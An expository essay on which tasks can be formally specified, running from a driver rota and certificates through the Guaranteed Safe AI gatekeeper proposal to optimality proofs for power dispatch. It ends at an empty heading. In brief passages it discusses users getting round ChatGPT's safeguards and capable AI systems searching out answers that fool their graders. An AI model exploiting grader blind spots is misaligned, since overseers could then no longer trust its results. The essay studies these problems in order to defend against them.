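# Which high-stakes tasks can be formally specified

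## What it means to specify a task formally

A formal specification is a statement, in a language with exact rules, of what counts as an acceptable answer or behaviour. The language may be a logic, a programming language or ordinary algebra, so long as each statement has only one meaning. Engineers write formal specifications for computer programs, chips and the controllers of aircraft and other machines. More recently, some AI researchers have proposed using them to contain advanced AI systems. The AI system could arrive at its answer by any means, but a small program would let the answer through only if it came with a proof that it met the specification. The proposal applies only to tasks that people can specify formally, which raises the question of which important tasks those are.

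### A rota for three drivers

A depot sends out one van each morning and one each evening, Monday to Friday. Its three drivers are Amir, Beth and Carl. The manager's request for next week's rota is one sentence: cover every round, don't wear anyone out, share the work fairly, and remember that Beth is away on Wednesday.

No program can check a rota against that sentence, because "wear out" and "fairly" have no exact meaning. So the manager writes down conditions:

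1. Each of the ten rounds has exactly one driver.
2. No driver takes both rounds on the same day.
3. No driver takes an evening round and then the next morning's round.
4. Beth takes no round on Wednesday.
5. No driver takes more than four rounds in the week.

In symbols, let x(d, s) be the driver on day d (1 to 5) and shift s (m or e). Condition 2 becomes x(d, m) ≠ x(d, e) for every day. Condition 3 becomes x(d, e) ≠ x(d+1, m) for days 1 to 4, and condition 5 becomes a count: for each driver p, at most four pairs (d, s) have x(d, s) = p. The five conditions together are the formal specification. Someone then proposes a rota:

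| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Amir | Beth |
| Tuesday | Carl | Beth |
| Wednesday | Carl | Amir |
| Thursday | Beth | Carl |
| Friday | Amir | Beth |

The check takes 24 small tests: ten to see that every round has a driver, five for condition 2, four for condition 3, two for Beth's Wednesday and three to count the rounds, one for each driver. The rota passes all of them, with three rounds for Amir, four for Beth and three for Carl. A program of a few lines could run these tests, and the result would be the same whether a person, a spreadsheet or an untrustworthy AI system had drawn up the rota.

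### Why checking can be easier than finding

There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to assign three drivers to ten rounds, and a computer can try them all in a moment. With 30 drivers and 200 rounds, the number of ways has 296 digits, which is too many to try. Checking one finished rota of that size takes only a few hundred tests. Each extra round multiplies the number of possible rotas by 30 but adds only a few tests to the check.

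McCarthy (1956), in *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines*, counted a problem as well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. The test must confirm a correct solution in a finite number of steps, but on a wrong one it may either report failure or run forever. A Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can carry out any such test, so solving a well-defined problem amounts to inverting a function, that is, finding an input n such that f(n) = r for a given function f and desired result r. McCarthy noted that one machine can solve every such problem that has a solution. It works through the possible inputs in order, giving each a limited number of steps at a time so that it never gets stuck on one. If no solution exists, the machine runs forever. Even when there is a solution, theS search is extremely slow, and McCarthy compared it to looking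 for a proof by going through all possible English essays.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, a founding document of the field, contains a slightly stricter version, in which a mechanical test must accept valid answers and reject invalid ones. Anyone who wants to guard real decisions with such a test needs the stricter version, or else a time limit after which any answer the test hasn't accepted is rejected. McCarthy also noted that some worthwhile problems are not well-defined, namely those where answers are more or less satisfactory and there is no way to decide in reasonable time whether a better one exists. The manager's task is one of these until someone replaces the word "fairly" with a count.

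A finished rota contains everything needed to test it, but other kinds of answer do not. Suppose the manager lowers the limit in condition 5 to three rounds, and a program reports that no rota exists. The manager could either trust the program or check all 59,049 possibilities. The program could avoid this by also showing that three drivers at three rounds each cover only nine of the ten rounds. That line of arithmetic is a certificate, which is data supplied with an answer so that a checker can confirm the answer meets the specification without repeating the search. A checker is a small trusted program that accepts or rejects a certificate.

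*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the idea with the problem of colouring a network's points red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. If this is possible, the colouring is the certificate. If it is not, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, because colours must alternate around a loop and cannot do so when the number of lines is odd. The user needs to know that this loop rules out a colouring of this network, but not why every uncolourable network contains such a loop. The user also doesn't have to trust or understand the program that found it. Only the checker needs careful examination, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*.

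However, checking an output can be as hard as producing it. Mehlhorn, in slides also titled *Certifying Algorithms*, gives the example of a program that sorts a list. One pass through the output shows whether it is in order, but showing that it contains the same items as the input is provably as hard as sorting. The solution is to prove once, in advance, that the program only swaps items, so that the checker only has to verify the order.

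### Specification, world model, verifier

The five conditions concern only what is written on the rota. The manager also needs the evening van to be back before the depot gates close at 22:00 (condition 6), which depends on traffic and loading as well as on the rota. To check this condition, the manager needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the surroundings used to prove that a specification holds. Suppose the evening van leaves at 16:00 and, under the model, a round takes between three and five and a half hours. The van is then back by 21:30 in every case the model allows, so condition 6 holds relative to the model.

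The proposal for advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has three parts. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI system affects the world, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model is needed to verify how outcomes relate to inputs (condition 6), since without it one can verify only how outputs relate to inputs (conditions 1 to 5).

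In their formal definition, π is the AI system's policy, its rule for choosing actions. A world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens and what the system observes next. A specification ψ takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. At the depot, ψ might be the probability that the van is home by 22:00 on all five evenings, and the permissible range might be anything above 0.99. The definition also requires the world model to include every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification. Those effects are few for a van round but many for an AI system that talks to millions of people.

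A verifier can provide less than a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels, from no guarantee, through increasingly thorough tests, to a sound bound on the probability of failure and a proof short enough for people to read. They note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, however complicated the system that found it. This makes it possible to place a gatekeeper between an AI system and the world, letting through only outputs with a valid certificate. The paper's examples range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate, but it is disputed whether the architecture can handle problems like the latter.

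### Safety properties and full specifications

Most proofs about systems establish something narrower than "it does the right thing". Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties to be proved into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must. In his first example, one process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them while another process takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages n always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. To prove it, Lamport attached a condition to each point in the two programs, then showed that the conditions hold at the start and that no single step of either process can break them. They therefore hold after any number of steps in any order, which is how a finite proof can cover more runs than anyone could test. But the same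 proof also covers a run in which only the first process ever moves, so that it fills the buffer and waits forever without any message being received.

Conditions 2 to 5 of the rota have the same weakness: a blank rota satisfies every one of them. Condition 1 rules the blank rota out, but even the whole list is a long way from a full specification, one that settles every respect in which an answer can be right or wrong. Nothing in it covers which driver knows the hospital route, or who has quarrelled with which customer. So a safety property is a partial specification, limited to what must never happen, and people can often write one for a task whose full specification is beyond them. On the scale that Dalrymple and colleagues use for specifications, hand-written rules for a few tractable properties stand at level 3. Level 7, the top, is a specification that encodes everything people might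 want in every context. (They use "safety" more broadly than Lamport, for the most important specifications of correct behaviour, so a "safety specification" in their sense may include things that must happen.)

### Two ways for a proved answer to go wrong

The rota passed all its tests, but Beth can still reasonably complain. Ten rounds split 4–3–3 is as even as possible for three drivers, but she has three of the five evenings, including Friday. The manager wanted fairness but specified only a limit on rounds. This difference between what a specification requires and what people want is called the specification gap. Here the manager can close it easily by adding a condition that nobody takes more than two evenings and giving Tuesday evening to Amir, after which the new rota passes. Fixing a specification one complaint at a time works well when mistakes are minor, but it is a poor method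 when the first mistake is a catastrophe.

In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) describes requirements as what people want to be true in the environment. A specification is a restricted form of requirement, with enough information for a programmer to build the machine without knowing more about the environment. The newsletter Computer Things explains that specialists in formal methods call a program correct when it conforms to its specification, whereas most people mean that it has no bugs, and a bug is anything that makes somebody say the program isn't working right. Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, says that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. If she is even roughly right, proofs that a program conforms to its specification do not address the main cause of such accidents.

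Suppose roadworks on Thursday stretch the evening round to seven hours, and the van returns at 23:00, after the gates are locked. Condition 6 states exactly what the manager wanted, so the specification is not at fault. The error is in the world model, which allowed only five and a half hours for the round. This difference between the world model and the world is called the model gap, and rewriting the conditions does not close it.

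In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) asked whether people could sleep more easily if the new computer systems were all proven correct. He answered no, because a program rests on a model of its problem, and a proof about the program doesn't establish how that model relates to the world. Ladkin calls this conclusion drastic and reads Smith as ruling out rigorous verification for any system designed from a model. That would be too strong, since a proof relative to a model still removes every error that doesn't come from a mismatch between the model and the world. It also makes the assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

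A guarantee can also account for doubt about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps supports confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that its conclusion holds in the real world. If the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in each evening round, this lower bound is about 95% for a week of five rounds but about 7% for a year of 260. The true figure may be much higher, since a round can depart from the model without being late, but the proof doesn't show that.

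### Guarantees from loose but true claims

A guarantee can rest on a bound when accurate prediction is impossible, as it is for traffic, weather or people. Suppose the evening van carries chilled food that must stay below 8°C. Nobody can predict the temperature minute by minute, because it depends on sunshine, queues and how long the driver spends at each door. But an engineer who knows the cooling unit and the insulation may be able to show that the temperature stays below 6°C, provided the unit runs and the doors are open for no more than ten minutes in the hour. That bound is enough to guarantee that the food stays below 8°C under those conditions.

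A world model of this type is called a sound over-approximation. It allows everything that can really happen, and possibly more. If R is the set of things that can really happen and M is the set the model allows, soundness means that R lies inside M, so whatever is proved to hold throughout M also holds throughout R. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The model would list a class of things a person might do, and the verifier would check the specification against each of them without trying to predict which the person will choose.

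This can fail in two ways. If the engineer can show only that the food stays below 12°C, the claim is true but useless, because it allows temperatures that spoil the food. If the model leaves out the possibility that the cooling unit breaks down, R no longer lies inside M and the guarantee is void. Guarding against one failure tends to cause the other. A modeller who keeps adding possibilities to be safe will eventually be unable to prove anything useful, or will have a gatekeeper that rejects many good answers along with the bad. The model has to be broad enough to contain R but narrow enough to allow a useful proof, and how much room that leaves depends on the domain.

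### Verifiable tasks are a wider class

A task is verifiable if its results can be graded reliably by any means, including tests and expert judges. Drawing up rotas is verifiable because an experienced dispatcher can look at a rota and say whether it will work, and other dispatchers will mostly agree. This does not make the task formally specifiable, because the dispatchers may be unable to write down the criteria they use. Researchers also sort tasks into crisp and fuzzy, according to whether there are clear criteria on which experts agree, and this distinction differs from both verifiability and formal specifiability.

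In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications and verifiers on separate scales. A pool of human judges is at level 1 for specifications and a standardised set of tests is at level 2 for verifiers, but they want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to run. McConnell and colleagues make this point about ordinary software, citing a bug in the Pentium processor as an example of what testing can miss. For AI systems, Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, whose users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Even a million miles of safe driving by an autonomous vehicle supports a claim only about similar roads and drivers, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such vehicles.

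Counting tasks that have a dependable grader as formally specifiable inflates estimates of what formal methods can do. Much of the work that AI systems now do well has such a grader, such as a test suite for code or a panel of specialists for a report. But good marks on a sample don't guarantee correctness in every case the world model allows. The error grows with the ability of the system under test. A capable system that searches for high marks may find bad answers that score well. The grader's past reliability is then a weak guide, because it was measured on answers from people who weren't searching for its blind spots. A valid certificate still guarantees that the answer meets the specification relative to the world model, however hard the system searched for it. The remaining risks are the specification gap and the model gap.

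## Ways of sorting tasks by how exactly they can be stated

Several people have tried to say which tasks can be stated exactly, but their schemes disagree, mostly because they had different uses in mind. Someone asking which problems a computer can solve will draw the line in a different place from someone asking which skills an AI system can learn by practice, and neither line is quite the one that matters for a formal guarantee.

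### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asked whether computer programs could handle problems without a clear structure, such as designing a house. He noted that "ill structured" is a leftover category, like "unidentified flying object", since it covers whatever is not well structured. So he began by listing six characteristics of a well-structured problem:

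1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine can carry it out.
2. The solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state that might come up on the way.
3. The solver can represent the moves between states, including moves that are worth considering but turn out to be illegal.
4. The solver can represent anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the description of what each move does matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
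6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Simon thought a formal definition was impossible, so he did not offer the list as one. Problems have these characteristics to varying degrees, depending partly on how powerful the solver is.

Very few problems have all six characteristics. Finding a proof in formal logic comes close, since a proof checker can test the result and the problem doesn't depend on facts about the outside world. But a stuck mathematician may find the proof by noticing an analogy with another one, and characteristic 4, read strictly, requires someone to have listed such resources in advance. In chess, the best move is exactly defined in principle, but finding it would usually take far too much computation, so programs choose the move that scores highest on an approximate formula. Simon called chess well structured over a single move but ill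 structured over a whole game, because the opponent's replies keep changing the problem.

The list is stricter than checking answers requires. Characteristic 4 matters for finding a proof, but a proof checker accepts any valid proof, however its author found it. Characteristic 5 requires complete accuracy, which no model of a physical system has. Simon pointed out that a robot's internal picture of its surroundings leaves out most of the detail and predicts the effects of its actions imperfectly. A sound over-approximation doesn't need complete accuracy. But a checker does need characteristic 1, which a house design lacks at the start.

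### Formalizing a problem piece by piece

The client tells the architect how many rooms the family needs and roughly what it can spend, but that isn't enough to test whether a finished design is acceptable. Nobody can list all the possible designs in advance either. Simon's list of building materials alone includes wood, Vermont marble, camel hides and ice. The architect handles this by dividing the problem into smaller ones. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, and the structure includes utilities such as heating.

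By this point the problem is quite exact. In Simon's example, the heating must keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Suppose the walls and roof have an area of A square feet, and each square foot loses k BTU of heat per hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside. The heating must then supply at least 75kA BTU per hour. If k is 0.1 and A is 3,000, this comes to 22,500 BTU per hour, and anyone can check a proposed furnace against that figure.

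Large organisations work in much the same way. Simon quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's 1923 account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set out the speed, range, armour and offensive qualities in general terms. Specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes, signalling and other areas then worked out their own parts, and about fourteen departments contributed to the final details. Each department had a fairly well-structured task. Towards the end, though, their requirements usually turned out to overlap, and the ship could not have the best of everything. The officers settled these conflicts at round-table conferences by seeking the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value, but they had no formula for that value. The trade-offs between the parts therefore remained inexact, even though dividing the problem had made most of the parts exact.

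Piecewise work also has drawbacks, which Simon describes. Designers tend to neglect how the parts affect each other. A late decision can undo an earlier one unnoticed, so the finished design may pass every test that people think of at the end and still violate a requirement it met months before. Other requirements never come to mind at all. A formal specification helps with the forgotten requirements, because a checker can run the whole list again on the finished design. It doesn't help with requirements that nobody thought of, and it doesn't close the model gap, since a roof designed to keep out rain can still leak, as Frank Lloyd Wright's often did.

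Simon concluded that it is only a slight exaggeration to say there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalized for a solver. The depot manager's rota fits this description. If Simon is right, whether a task is formally specifiable depends partly on how much work people have already put into formalizing it, so the answer can change. But his example of the battleship suggests that this work doesn't always succeed, even when many departments take part.

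### Three prospects for specifying safety

A debate about careers in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) produced a scheme for a single task, that of making advanced AI safe. It distinguishes three cases:

- People eventually write down what safety means and turn it into something that a computer can check.
- They write it down in mathematical or philosophical terms, but nobody can turn it into a computation.
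- They never manage to write it down.

Safety as a whole can be formally verified only in the first case, which is hard to reach. In *Human Compatible*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell sketches the kind of theorem he would like to prove: a machine built in a certain way will, with very high probability, behave almost as well for humans as any machine with the same capabilities could. This statement is clear enough to discuss, but no program can compute how good a machine's behaviour is for humans.

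The line between the first two cases is blurred, because a specification that looks impossible to compute may only need better tools, and one that takes ten times as much engineering effort as its rivals may be of no practical use. A more serious weakness is that the scheme assumes safety must be specified as a whole or not at all. Engineers can specify ordinary software in parts. A bank's developers, for example, may prove that checking a password leaks no information and leave the rest of the website unverified. ARIA, a British research funding agency, also lists separate domains for its work on guarantees, and some of them are much easier to specify than safety in general.

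### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

People who train language models tend to sort tasks by how well anyone can judge the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses AI researcher Jan Leike's spectrum of research tasks, which runs from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. It is harder to specify what makes an output good for a fuzzy task, such as working out the implications of a research paper, and reasonable experts may disagree.

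Bowkis and colleagues also count identifying objects in images as fuzzy, although people seldom disagree about whether a photograph shows a bus. They therefore add a second distinction, between fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise and those that are hard. Recognising a bus is easy to supervise, because people judge the answer well even if they can't say how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much, since they tend to make the same mistake.

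This second distinction is needed because experts can agree and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues note that 19th-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of supporting evidence. A panel of those physicists would have said confidently that the aether existed, and anyone judging by their agreement would have called the question of its existence crisp.

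Ajeya Cotra had earlier used the word "fuzzy" in a narrower sense. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, she called a task fuzzy if no simple algorithm or hard-coded rule provides an adequate training signal for it. Her main example is giving health advice, which she contrasts with the board game Go. Go is not fuzzy by her definition, even where experts can't judge a move, because a program can tell who has won. That signal was enough to train AlphaGo Zero, which probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good.

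An adequate training signal is much weaker than a formal specification of a good answer. A win shows that the moves were good enough to beat one opponent, but some may have been mistakes. These errors largely average out in training over many games, but they matter when a gatekeeper has to accept or reject one particular answer.

Some research falls between these extremes. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people can check it. The easiest work to check aims to improve a number. Normal science is harder to check, but people can test it against data, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of doing so. Conceptual research is harder still, because people can check it only by thinking about it. This scale leaves open whether the number in the easiest case measures what people want, which is the specification gap again.

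### What makes a task easy to train on

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. His "law" is that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and he predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions for verifiability: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions are easy to rank by quality.

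Wei includes speed, volume and ranking because they help with training, but a gatekeeper can often do without them. A proof that takes a week to check would be too slow for training, but a week is acceptable when deciding whether to build a dam meant to last a century. Wei's standard is also too weak in one respect, because he counts a set of test cases with ample coverage as a good way to verify code, and bad code can still pass tests. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that conventional programs easily automate what people can specify, while neural networks easily automate what people can verify. Economists' scores for the tasks in each occupation also mostly measure AI performance, so they are of little use for judging what can be proved.

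Wei adds to Simon's point about preparation that people can often make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or tests for a programming exercise. But somebody must first be able to establish the right answers, and on many tasks nobody can.

### Costly checks and missing criteria

"Hard to verify" is a leftover category, like "ill structured", and it covers tasks that have little in common. *Benchmarking real work*, an essay on evaluating AI systems, distinguishes tasks that are hard to evaluate because their goal is unclear from those whose goal is known but where it is hard to check whether anyone has achieved it.

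In Wei's example, anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Researchers could still set the criterion before the study begins, such as fewer deaths over ten years than in a comparison group. No such criterion exists for whether a speech is moving.

When a check is hard to carry out, more money or a better experiment can make it easier, and a certificate sometimes removes most of the work. When there is no criterion to check against, people first have to decide what they want, and they may never agree, as happens with the public questions that planners call wicked problems.

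A check can also be too dangerous to carry out. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and suggests that the lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be one component of fuzziness. Everyone agrees, for example, that the dam should hold in the worst flood the valley can produce, but waiting for that flood would be a dangerous way to test it. Formal methods have the most to offer in such cases, because a proof about a world model can replace a trial that would be too slow or too dangerous. But if the criterion is missing, there is nothing to prove, and a better world model won't help.

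### Four questions to ask of any task

None of these schemes settles whether a formal guarantee is possible for a given task, but together they point to four questions:

1. Can someone write down the possible states and actions?
2. Do people agree on the aim, and can a program compute whether an answer meets it?
3. Does the world model cover everything that can really happen?
4. If a full specification is out of reach, would a safety property be enough?

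The first three questions are close to items on Simon's list, except that question 3 is about coverage, while he required complete accuracy. His list has no equivalent of question 4. A useful guarantee requires a yes to questions 1 and 3 and to at least one of questions 2 and 4. Question 3 does not apply when the specification concerns only the answer itself.

A sudoku passes easily. Each of its 81 cells is empty or holds a digit from 1 to 9, so there are 10⁸¹ possible states, and the only action is to write a digit in a cell. Everyone agrees on the aim, and a program can test whether it has been met by checking that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. Nothing outside the grid matters, so question 3 is trivial. Question 4 doesn't arise. The obvious safety property, that no digit appears twice in a row, column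 or box, would not be enough, because a blank grid also satisfies it.

Suppose a family wants a eulogy for a grandmother. The possible texts are easy to describe, since they are all the strings of letters up to some length. But the states that matter are in the mourners' minds, and nobody knows how to specify those formally. The aim is just as hard to specify, because her daughter wants comfort, her brother wants the speech to be honest about her temper, and no program can compute whether a text achieves either. A world model loose enough to include every possible reaction could not be used to prove that a text would comfort anyone, and a narrower one might leave out a reaction that somebody actually has.

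The answer to question 4 is somewhat better. A program can check that the text spells her name correctly and has no more than 500 words. At 100 words a minute or faster, the speech will take at most five minutes, but a world model for a funeral should allow for pauses if the speaker cries. The family may also want no mention of her divorce. A program can search for the word "divorce" and her former husband's name, but it may miss a remark about "those difficult years". These checks may be enough if the family mainly fears a misspelt name or an overlong speech, but if they are worried about what the brother will say, they will have to read the text themselves.

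## Scheduling, logistics and power dispatch

The depot rota is one of many tasks that involve deciding who or what does which job, when, and at what cost. Airlines assign crews to flights, drug companies assign stock to countries, and grid operators decide which power stations run. Specialists have written such problems as equations and inequalities since the 1940s, so much of the formalizing that Simon described is already done. A plan is then a list of numbers, and a program can confirm that it is feasible by testing it against each constraint, as with the rota. But a grid operator usually also wants the cheapest plan, and the plan alone doesn't prove that no cheaper one exists.

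### Proving that a plan is the cheapest

Suppose a town needs 150 MW of electricity for the next hour. Plant A charges 20 euros per MWh and plant B charges 50, and each can supply up to 100 MW. If a and b are their outputs in MW, the task is to minimise 20a + 50b subject to:

- a + b = 150
- 0 ≤ a ≤ 100
- 0 ≤ b ≤ 100

The obvious plan is to run the cheap plant at full power and get the rest from the other. That gives a = 100 and b = 50, at a cost of 2,000 + 2,500 = 4,500 euros. To prove that no plan costs less, rewrite the cost:

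20a + 50b = 50(a + b) − 30a

The outputs must add up to 150 MW, so the first term is 50 × 150 = 7,500 in every feasible plan. A can produce at most 100 MW, so the second term subtracts at most 30 × 100 = 3,000. Every feasible plan therefore costs at least 7,500 − 3,000 = 4,500 euros. The numbers 50 and 30 are the certificate of optimality, and the checker only has to do the arithmetic.

Economists call these numbers dual prices. An extra MWh of demand would cost 50 euros, since B would have to supply it. An extra MW of capacity at A would save 30 euros, since it would replace power at 50 euros with power at 20. If the solver had returned 40 and 20 instead of 50 and 30, the same argument would give a valid lower bound of 40 × 150 − 20 × 100 = 4,000 euros, which is too low to prove the plan optimal.

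The method works for any linear program, which is a problem with a linear cost and linear constraints. Any such problem can be written as minimising c·x subject to Ax ≥ d and x ≥ 0, where x is the plan, c lists the costs, and A and d describe the constraints. The certificate is a list y of non-negative numbers, one for each constraint in Ax ≥ d, such that Aᵀy ≤ c. Every feasible plan then satisfies c·x ≥ y·Ax ≥ y·d, so y·d is a lower bound on the cost. By the strong duality theorem, whenever a linear program has an optimum, some y gives a bound equal to the optimal cost, so every optimal plan has a short certificate.

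### Plants that are either on or off

Many power stations cannot run at very low output. Suppose B must either be off or produce at least 60 MW. The old plan had B producing 50 MW, which is no longer allowed. A cannot supply the town alone, so B has to run at 60 MW and A drops to 90 MW. The cost rises to 1,800 + 3,000 = 4,800 euros.

To express the new rule, the modeller adds a variable u that equals 1 if B is on and 0 if it is off, and requires 60u ≤ b ≤ 100u. Dual prices work only for variables that can take any value in a range, so the solver first relaxes the problem by letting u be any number from 0 to 1. At u = 0.6, B may produce from 36 to 60 MW, so the relaxed problem still allows the old plan, and the lowest cost is still 4,500 euros. No choice of dual prices can prove a bound higher than this, which is 300 euros below the true optimum.

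Branching closes the gap by treating the two possibilities for B separately:

- If B is off, the town gets at most 100 MW, so no plan is feasible.
- If B is on, then b ≥ 60, and the cost is 20a + 50b = 20(a + b) + 30b ≥ 20 × 150 + 30 × 60 = 4,800.

Every plan falls under one of these cases, so the minimum is 4,800 euros. The certificate now has a branch for each case, and each branch ends with a line of arithmetic.

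Scheduling ten plants over 24 hours involves 240 on/off decisions, and the number of possible combinations has 73 digits. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them by abandoning a branch as soon as its lower bound reaches the cost of the best plan found so far. In bad cases the search tree still grows exponentially, and the certificate of optimality grows with it. Operators can stop early if they accept a plan that may cost slightly more than the optimum. If the best plan so far costs 4,900 euros and the lower bound is 4,800, the unfinished tree proves that the plan is at most about 2% more expensive than the optimum.

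### Checking the solver's work

Solvers for these problems are large programs, and most of them round numbers as they run. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a widely used open-source solver, nobody can currently verify a program of that complexity. SCIP can instead write a certificate in a format called VIPR, a practice known as proof logging. Most steps in a certificate resemble the ones above. Some add up constraints with suitable multipliers, and an "unsplitting" step combines the results of two branches. Others round, so a limit of 3.7 running plants can become a limit of three. One program that checks these files has been formally verified.

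*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) reports that writing certificates increased the total solving time from about 5 hours to 11.5 hours on a hard problem, a case of a mathematical conjecture about overlapping sets. The certificates took up 14 GB, and checking them took only 33 minutes of processor time.

Checking an answer is generally easier than finding it, but it can take longer in practice, because a fast solver may take a great many steps and the checker has to go through them one by one. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) used another system, VeriPB, which handles constraints on yes/no variables. Writing the proofs added only 10.7% to the running time in the median case, but checking them took nearly six times as long as solving. VeriPB finished checking 712 of the 741 solved problems within the limit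 of ten hours each.

The same experiments also caught errors. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, wrongly reported an optimum nine times, on four of the problems. A version of SCIP designed to avoid rounding errors gave four wrong results. In power dispatch, a plan wrongly reported as optimal could still be feasible, so the error might only make customers pay slightly too much. Such an error is more serious when an engineer uses a solver to find the worst overload that any single failure could cause, because the optimum is then the safety claim itself, and a wrong one could hide a dangerous failure.

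According to *The Refutation Gap* (2026), the main track of the annual competition for logical satisfiability solvers has required proof logging for about a decade. Optimization now has certificates too, but they often cover only part of the argument. In the work on overlapping sets, the researchers divided the problem into 38 pieces. Certificates covered the pieces, but the separate check that they made up the whole problem had no certificate. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) covers more of the argument for planning problems, where a solver looks for an optimal sequence of actions to reach a goal. Its verifier also confirms that the constraints in the proof correctly encode the original task.

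*RPX* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that rewrite an optimization problem to make it easier to solve. A certificate relates the new version to the old one and shows how to turn a solution of one into a solution of the other, so the user doesn't need to trust the agent. But someone still has to write the first version, and there is no earlier version to check it against.

### From one hour to a national grid

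Grid operators solve a larger version of the on/off problem, called unit commitment, to decide which power stations to start for the next day. Starting a station costs money, and it may then have to run for several hours. Its output can also change only gradually, so the model includes the constraint |p(t) − p(t − 1)| ≤ R, where p(t) is the output in hour t and R is a fixed limit. All these rules are linear once the model has on/off variables, so branch and bound and VIPR certificates still work.

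Operators also want the power to stay on if something breaks. The N-1 criterion requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one component. The plan that costs 4,800 euros fails this criterion, because if A stops, B can supply at most 100 of the 150 MW. No plan for the two plants can meet it, so the town needs a third plant or a connection to its neighbours. The proof that 4,800 euros was the minimum was correct, but the specification did not include breakdowns.

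The example also treats electricity as if the plants poured it into a tank and the town drew it out. On a real grid, power flows along lines, and most lines carry alternating current. If V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends of a line, θ is the difference in phase between them, and X is a property of the line called its reactance, then, ignoring losses, the line carries

P = V₁V₂ sin θ / X

There is also reactive power, which surges back and forth each cycle without delivering energy on balance. The amount entering the line at the first end is

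Q = (V₁² − V₁V₂ cos θ) / X

Too much reactive power in an area pushes its voltage up, and too little lets it sag.

These equations make the problem non-convex, so a point halfway between two allowed states might not be allowed. If V₁, V₂ and X are all 1, then P = sin θ. A phase difference of 0° with no power flowing is allowed, and so is 60° with a flow of about 0.87. Halfway between them is 30° with a flow of about 0.43, but sin 30° is 0.5, so the line can't be in that state. Without convexity, there may again be a gap between the best bound from dual prices and the true optimum, even if every plant is on.

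One way around this is to assume that all voltages are at their nominal values and phase differences are small, and to replace sin θ with θ. Many electricity markets use the resulting linear equations. But they are an approximation, not a sound over-approximation. They leave out reactive power, so an operator who has proved a plan optimal in this model still doesn't know whether the voltages will stay within limits.

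A relaxation gives a lower bound on the cost. Let c = V₁V₂ cos θ and s = V₁V₂ sin θ. Both flows are then linear in c, s and the squared voltages, and the difficulty is confined to one equation, c² + s² = V₁²V₂². Replacing the equals sign with ≤ makes the problem convex. The relaxed problem still includes every state the grid can be in, so its lowest cost can't exceed the true minimum. But it also includes impossible states. The phase differences around a loop of lines must add up to zero, yet the relaxation allows a triangle in which the phase drops by 10° along each side, a total of 30°. If the solver's answer is a possible state, it is the true optimum. Otherwise a gap remains. Engineers can narrow it by splitting the ranges of voltage and phase into smaller pieces and solving each separately, but this is slow on a grid with thousands of connection points.

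Testing a plan is much easier. A program puts the proposed voltages and phases into the equations and checks that everything balances within a small tolerance. For safety, this test is usually more important than checking the cost, because a slightly expensive plan is much better than one that overloads a line. But the equations describe a grid that has settled, so they don't cover the seconds after a disturbance, when the machines on the grid are still responding to each other.

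### The Iberian blackout

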